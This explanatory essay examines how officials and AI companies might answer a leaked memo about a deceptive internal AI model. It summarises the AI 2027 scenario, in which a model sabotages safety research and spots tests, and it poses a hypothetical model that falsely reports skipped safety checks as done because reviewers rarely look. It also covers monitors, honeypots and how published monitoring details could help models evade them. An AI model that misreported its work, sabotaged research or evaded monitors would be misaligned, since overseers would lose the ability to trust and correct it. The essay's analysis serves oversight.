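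Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says that the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to questions. An unanswered message is weaker evidence of deliberate silence than a refusal to comment, since the office may just have been slow. But one of Politico's two sources was a senior administration official, who was apparently willing to explain the policy anonymously. Briefings of this kind got British ministers into trouble over Apple's encryption notice, after the tribunal inferred that senior people had authorised them.

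President Trump was much more dismissive in public than his administration was in private. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He was not answering a particular leak, but anyone inside a company who later reported such a danger would be contradicting the president. On 4 October he announced a task force on advanced AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

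On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He was now arguing about how much governments should do about the risk, rather than whether it was real. The weaknesses in encryption gave his officials a practical reason to take the companies' warnings seriously. They did not prove his earlier remark wrong, because such weaknesses have little to do with human extinction.

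### Accusing the critics

Officials often suggest that a leaker serves a foreign power, but in arguments about AI, critics have more often been accused of serving a competitor or their own business.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would suit it and hurt smaller firms. His evidence was mainly the company's support for state regulation and an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark about why AI frightened him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that critics were misrepresenting the company's positions, and listed policies on which it agreed with the administration. Anthropic's commercial interest in how governments regulate AI is a good reason to examine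 the rules it proposes, but it doesn't show that the dangers are invented.

OpenAI has made similar accusations in its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. When it countersued him in April 2025, it accused him of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow its business and gain control of AI technology for himself, Fortune reported. Later that year it subpoenaed information from several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Johnston's Midas Project and Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

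Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and its support for Musk raised questions about who was behind the group. Encode and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about a California safety bill, and accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying for other people's campaigns. But Encode's brief supporting Musk showed only that it agreed with him about the restructuring, which had little to do with messages about a state bill.

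None of the official replies to the 2026 leaks described here accused the sources of working for China, a rival or a donor. China came up instead as a reason to keep secrets and avoid strict regulation. Companies have a reason not to accuse their own staff, because an employer that calls dozens of its researchers disloyal may lose them to a competitor.

### What companies confirmed and what they left alone

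The table leaves out cases that companies disclosed entirely on their own initiative.

| What came out | How it came out | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leaked documents | Accepted the agreements, but Altman denied knowing about the threat to equity |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers | Confirmed, and compared with earlier disclosures |
| Request to keep models from British testers | Anonymous sources | No immediate response |
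| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Newspaper report with a company interview | Confirmed, with reasons |
| Employees' fears about internal models | Anonymous sources | Described safety policies without addressing the main claims |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Press reports and an NSA warning | Confirmed, with reassurance |
| NSA request to pause research | Anonymous sources | Neither confirmed nor denied |

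In three of the seven cases, the reply confirmed the leak and added context, and three replies did not answer the central claim. Only one reply contained a denial, which was about what Altman knew, and nobody called a document forged.

Seven cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. A company that convincingly denies a story before publication may persuade the reporter to drop it, so successful denials are probably missing from the record. Most of the replies also came from two companies that discuss the dangers of AI more openly than many businesses discuss their products' faults.

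Companies mostly confirmed what others had already announced or could check for themselves. Anyone could read the wiki's edit history, and the NSA had disclosed the discoveries about encryption three days before the joint statement. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI described faults that only its own staff had measured. The replies were least informative about the internal models and the request to pause, for which outsiders had only anonymous sources.

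## How these tactics would work on a leak about AI misalignment

Axios's sources described their fears about internal models but supplied no documents. The best-known account of what might happen if someone also leaked documents is fictional.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and runs its cybersecurity. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, so the public has never heard of the model.

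In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned, and an older model that monitors it finds signs of this in September 2027. Random noise added to a model should make it perform worse, but it makes copies of Agent-4 better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes, which detect what a model is processing internally, also pick up ideas about deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 does unrelated tasks. The company's safety researchers write a memo and ask to stop using the model while they investigate. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

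A whistleblower then gives the memo to the New York Times, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also describes tests in which the model was alarmingly good at helping to make biological weapons. The public is furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the safety team, and European leaders demand a pause.

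In *AI 2027*, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies respond that America is in an arms race and has to win it. The White House, which is frightened too, sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain and tells the public that the company used to be out of control but now has proper oversight. The scenario has two endings. In the one its authors found more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company is officially adding safety measures, but in practice it makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs without correcting the misalignment.

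All these official replies are counter-narratives. Nobody in the scenario calls the memo a forgery, denies its findings or accuses the whistleblower of working for China, although the foreign bots would make that accusation easy. The scenario seems to assume that officials will accept the document at once and that Congress will not believe their explanation. That is reasonable for a memo whose authors Congress can subpoena, but it leaves out the tactics that governments have used most successfully to gain time. The British government refused to confirm its notice to Apple for 21 months. In the scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, so a refusal that lasted one month could take OpenBrain past the point where anyone could act on the memo.

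"AI 2027" also assumes that someone is still willing to leak. When the Defense Department requires security clearances five months before the leak, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers.

### A hypothetical memo and twelve logs

The tactics are easier to compare when applied to the same leak, so this section uses a hypothetical one. A large American company uses an unreleased model to write code and to check its next model for safety faults. A weaker model monitors this model by reading a log of each work session, which contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning and its actions. In one month the monitor reads 100,000 logs and flags 140 as suspicious. In twelve of the flagged sessions, the model reported completing safety checks that it had skipped, and wrote in its reasoning that reviewers rarely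 opened the raw results.

Three researchers write a memo about the twelve sessions. They conclude that the model is deceiving its overseers and recommend that the company stop using it for safety work. Managers order some retraining but keep using the model. An employee then gives a newspaper the memo and the twelve logs, but not the other 128 that the monitor flagged. A government agency has also privately tested the model.

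### Refusing to confirm the memo

Officials could not normally classify the company's logs, because the government neither owns nor controls them. They could classify the agency's test results, especially if these concerned cyberattacks or weapons, and the company might have promised not to discuss them. The company could then tell reporters that it cannot comment on government testing, and the agency could refer questions about the product to the company. Both statements might be true, but neither the company nor the agency would have said whether the memo was accurate.

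A request under the Freedom of Information Act would not get reporters much further. The Act covers the agency but not the company. The agency could give a Glomar response if the fact that it had tested the model was itself secret. Or it could admit to having records and withhold them under the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

A refusal to comment would work best for a company that never discussed its unreleased models. But the leading developers have published detailed accounts of how their models misbehave, so a sudden silence would look suspicious. A company also can't plead ignorance, because it knows whether its researchers wrote the memo. Its best argument for silence is that describing its monitoring would help people or models evade it. But it could keep those details secret and still say whether it had taken the model off safety work.

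Subpoenas would do the most to weaken a refusal to confirm the leak. In *AI 2027*, Congress subpoenas the administration and the company together, so neither can easily refer questions to the other. Witnesses could still ask to testify in closed session, and the public would then depend on legislators to report what they had heard.

### Denying that anything is wrong

There is no agreed test for the claim that "the model is under control". A spokesperson who says it might mean that the model has done no damage, that the company can switch it off, or that the monitor would catch any misbehaviour. The twelve logs are consistent with all three meanings, including the last, because the monitor did catch the model.

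A company can also truthfully say "We have no evidence of misalignment" if it has not looked, or if its managers consider the memo inconclusive. In *AI 2027*, some OpenBrain researchers and executives consider the evidence against Agent-4 inconclusive. Weeks before the memo, OpenBrain assured the president that its systems were extensively tested and "fully obedient", and it may well have believed this.

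A denial can also depend on an unusual definition, as Clapper's did when he explained what he meant by "collection". In the scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before deploying them. But the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company. OpenBrain could therefore say it had kept its promise to the institute while Agent-4 was running most of its research.

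The most persuasive denial might be that engineers had tried to reproduce the behaviour and failed. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can respond differently to the same instructions. In the hypothetical case the deception appeared in 12 of 100,000 sessions, or about one in 8,300. If the company ran 1,000 similar sessions, it would have only about an 11 percent chance of seeing the behaviour even once. It could then announce, quite honestly, that it had found nothing in a thousand attempts. By the odds rule, this should lower a reader's belief in the leak from 50 percent to only about 47 percent. The company would need about 25,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour. (It might need far fewer if it repeated exactly the tasks in the leaked logs, because some tasks probably tempt the model more than others.)

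A denial deserves more weight if the company says how many sessions it ran, what it was looking for and who checked the results. Denying the leak is riskier for the company if the newspaper has more documents. For example, executives who say they never saw the memo may find that the newspaper also has the list of people who received it.

A false denial could also break California law, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The July text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was narrower. It prohibited knowingly false statements in the report that a developer must publish when it deploys a model, so it would not have covered a press statement about an internal model.

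### Attacking the employee

Officials could easily find a connection that makes the employee look suspicious. AI researchers often move between rival companies, so the employee may have former colleagues at a competitor or be negotiating for a job there. Many researchers also belong to a fairly small community of people who worry about AI risk, attend the same events and rely on some of the same donors. If foreign accounts spread the story, as the bots do in *AI 2027*, officials can point out that it serves a rival state, although that wouldn't show that the rival state arranged the leak.

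An employee's commitment to AI safety could make them more likely to see deception in an innocent log, but it could also be why they were reading the logs. The memo has three other authors and the newspaper has the logs, so readers would not have to rely on the employee's judgement. An accusation of bias would do more damage if the employee had described the logs only from memory.

A company might also say that it dismissed the employee for an unrelated reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues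 argue that almost nobody in this position can prove retaliation, and that other employees notice this.

Officials would struggle to portray some leakers as self-interested. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, so he was not criticising the company for money. Taking that risk doesn't show that his criticisms were right, though, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

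Companies would also have trouble calling the employee an alarmist after what their own leaders have said. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A government that had dismissed such warnings could more easily use that label.

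### Calling the logs fake

The logs are plain text, with no equivalent of the digital signature that showed Donna Brazile's emails were real. A forger could ask any capable chatbot to write a convincing set. A more careful forger could take a genuine log of a model making a mistake and add one sentence about reviewers not opening the raw results, so that the model seems to have exploited its overseers' inattention.

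The variation between runs also helps the company. It can deny that the model gives answers like the leaked one, and offer a dozen different answers to the same instructions as proof, even though all of them, including the leaked one, could be real. The company could not deny a leaked email this way, because its server either sent the email or did not.

Journalists would therefore concentrate on the details surrounding the model's words, such as file names, project codes and internal tool names, which other employees might confirm. The memo may be easier to authenticate than the logs because it has named authors, who can deny writing it or decline to deny it. The company might also accidentally confirm that the documents are real, for example by demanding that the newspaper return its confidential property.

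Someone with access to the model could test the logs more directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an investigator could give it the original instructions, followed by the leaked text, and check how likely it was to produce each word. A sentence that a person had inserted might contain several words the model would almost never produce in that context. The test requires the complete log, the right version of the model and its settings, all of which belong to the party calling the log fake.

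The company would take a large risk by claiming forgery, because dozens of its own staff could know that the claim was false. Saying that it could not verify the documents would be safer, and the company might gain the liar's dividend without giving anyone a claim to disprove.

### Accepting the logs and explaining them

The company could instead accept that the logs are authentic but say that they came from an artificial test. Developers do run such tests. In *AI 2027*, researchers build honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In one, they tell the model that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. A good honeypot has to look real to the model, so its log will probably also look real to a newspaper reader, and perhaps to an employee from another team.

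The claim that the session was a test is therefore plausible, and no one can refute it from the logs alone. But a real test should also have records of its design, purpose and schedule, probably made before the session began. A dated test plan would strongly support the company's claim. Without one, a claim first made after the leak is weak. Even if the session was a test, the result still matters, because developers run these tests to find out what a model might do in real use.

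This argument has legal consequences. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior" and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. California's law uses almost the same words. A company that classified the twelve sessions as part of a test would be reassuring the public and also deciding that it had nothing to report.

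The company could also call the behaviour a harmless error. Models do claim to have finished work that they have not done, often without any sign of a plan, and OpenAI similarly described its agents' interference with monitoring as possible over-persistence. If the errors were random, the model should sometimes report skipping a check that it had actually completed. Errors that always make the model look better are more suspicious, though training that rewards finished work could produce them without any intention to deceive. The remark about reviewers is harder to explain as an error, because an innocent mistake does not depend on who will notice it. The noise test in *AI 2027* uses similar reasoning, since ordinary incompetence should not improve when someone adds noise to the model.

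Finally, the company could say that it had found and fixed the problem. This is the official reply that succeeds in the scenario. It is also one of the hardest to assess from outside, because retraining can teach a model either to stop misbehaving or to hide its misbehavior, and both would reduce the number of flags.

### What outsiders could check

If the logs had come from a model the public could use, anyone could give it the same instructions and count how often it misbehaved. They would need the same version, the company's hidden instructions and similar software tools. Because the misbehavior appeared in only one session in 8,300, they would also need a good deal of money to run enough sessions. But different groups could test the model independently and compare results, and the company could not choose whose results to accept.

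None of this works for an internal model, because outsiders can't run it. The company might release the model later, but it would probably have retrained it by then, and the twelve failures might have disappeared. A fair check would need a preserved copy of the version that produced the logs. In Sverdlovsk, the preserved evidence was tissue samples that two pathologists had hidden. An AI company could prevent the check just by continuing to improve its product, without destroying anything.

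Companies could make their logs much easier to authenticate. At the end of each session, a system could compute a hash of the log and send it to an outside body that records the time. The hash would not reveal the log's contents. If an employee later leaked a log, the outside body could compute its hash and check it against the recorded ones. A forged log would not match. The company also could not secretly rewrite or delete a log, because the recorded hash would no longer match any log it held.

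This would prove only that the system had recorded those words at that time. It would not show whether the session was a test. If the model ran the company's cybersecurity, as Agent-4 does, it might be able to alter a log before the system computed the hash. The company could also no longer call a genuine log fake, so it may not adopt such a system unless a regulator requires it. An employee acting alone could time-stamp copies of the files, but that would show only that the files existed by a certain date, not that they were genuine.

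Independent testers could do the most to check the leak, if the company let them in. They could run the preserved model, read all 140 flagged logs and interview the people who wrote the memo. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it depends on companies' cooperation, and the White House has reportedly asked two companies to delay cooperating. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

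The FRONTIER Act's July text would give licensed outside organisations access to the unredacted records, staff and systems of the very largest developers. Their reviews would also cover models that a company used only internally. They would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months and would have to describe any material limits on what they could see.

Even with access to the model, testers face two problems. A capable model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Agent-4 does this in the scenario, recognising tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. Old logs of real work could therefore be better evidence than a new test. Testers may also have promised confidentiality, which could leave them in Senator Wyden's position, knowing that a public denial is false but unable to say so.

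### What the law requires

An employee who leaks a memo may reveal something the company has already had to report to a regulator. American and European laws now require some such reports, but hardly any of the information reaches the public.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | When a company must report deception by a model | Deadline | Protection for employees who report risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
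| California, SB 53 | In force | Outside a test designed to cause it, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days | Some safety staff |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | On terms close to California's | 72 hours | None in the Act, but a general state law may help |
| European Union, AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | If it leads to serious harm | Without undue delay | A separate directive, for breaches of the Act |
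| US FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | On terms close to California's | 72 hours | Separate bills would provide it |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters, the largest developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers must report an incident that threatens imminent harm within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

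The public cannot request the incident reports, the risk summaries or employees' reports, because the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts them from California's public records law. Officials may pass reports to the legislature or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 the state will publish a report on the incidents, but Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymized, so readers will not learn which models were involved. A newspaper with the hypothetical memo could not use the report to find out whether the company had reported the twelve sessions.

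SB 53 also protects whistleblowing employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this as too narrow. An engineer who came across the logs while repairing a server might not be protected. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law leaves out the organisations that evaluate models, and that the danger must meet a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The law protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but does not mention newspapers.

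New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, IRMI explains, and individuals cannot sue a company for breaking the law. The state's Department of Financial Services will write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill protected whistleblowers and required outside audits. Legislators dropped both provisions, which would have mattered for a leak. However, New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public safety as well as crimes, which is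 unusual among the states.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breakdown of critical infrastructure, so twelve skipped safety checks that hurt nobody would probably not count. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only in the United States may fall outside it.

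European law gives more protection to people who go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect someone who publicly discloses a breach if they have already reported it through official channels and seen no proper response, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. But the directive only covers reports of breaches of the law, and a researcher in San Francisco would gain little from European employment rights.

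The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the same standard to AI workers. In June 2026, its supporters proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard the proposal's main strength, because much of what worries AI researchers is not yet illegal. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who warned a government body about a dangerous model.

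Congress has been slow to act on this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate that month, and leading executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

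Part of the dispute has been whether a federal law should override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the summer, combined incident reporting and whistleblower protection with a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought the restriction would make it harmful overall. Hashim and colleagues note that the three main bills now before Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

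Even the FRONTIER Act's July text would leave the company considerable discretion. Its 72 hours begin when the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and managers who regard the twelve sessions as errors may never reach that point. Members of the public could also send confidential reports, but the official in charge, who would have to review every report from a developer, could choose whether to read theirs. The government's yearly account to Congress would be anonymized and would leave out anything that might harm national security.

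None of these American laws and bills clearly protects an employee who takes the logs straight to a newspaper. If the logs included classified test results, the government could prosecute the employee under the Espionage Act.

### How the denial could be true

The hypothetical company may be right that its model is not deceiving anyone. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one honest session in every 1,000. It would then flag about 100 of the month's 100,000 sessions even if the model never misbehaved. The monitor flagged 140, but an error rate of 1.4 per 1,000 would explain all of them, and the company may not know the rate that precisely. Someone looking for deception could easily pick the twelve most alarming of the 140 flagged logs. The newspaper's readers would see those twelve without knowing how many ordinary logs there were.

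The researchers who wrote the memo might also have missed something. Another team may have been running a test they did not know about, or a software fault may have sent the model a false message that the checks were complete. Their colleagues may have read the same logs and disagreed. A leak often contains one side of an internal argument, because the people who lost it have the stronger motive to leak. In *AI 2027* the worried researchers are right, but they have no conclusive proof, and a harmless model with unreliable probes could produce similar evidence.

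An accurate leak can also do harm. Logs of a model's work might contain usable attack software, and the New York Times article in the scenario reveals to the world, including terrorists, that OpenBrain's model is extremely good at helping with biological weapons. Logs would also show how the monitor works. Developers train new models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a published account of the monitoring could teach a later model how to avoid it. The researchers in *AI 2027* try to remove references to honeypots from their training data for this reason, although the models guess that such tests exist anyway. Most of these dangers come from technical details, which a newspaper can leave out.

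Officials might add that a public outcry could force a careful company to stop while a less careful rival carried on. OpenBrain's leaders reason this way about China. The argument is worth considering, but it would apply equally if the model were deceiving everyone, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether the denial is true.

False alarms also hurt the credibility of people who worry about AI. In the scenario's later months, the public remembers earlier predictions of AI-enabled bioweapons and market crashes that never came true, and dismisses the people warning about Agent-4's successor as Luddites. If a newspaper published twelve misleading logs now, the next employee with real evidence would find it harder to get people to listen.

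The hypothetical company is better able to defend a true denial than its employee is to expose a false one, because it holds the other 128 flagged logs, the monitor's error rate, the schedule of tests and the model itself. It could show all of these to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish a conclusion, without releasing anything that would help an attacker.
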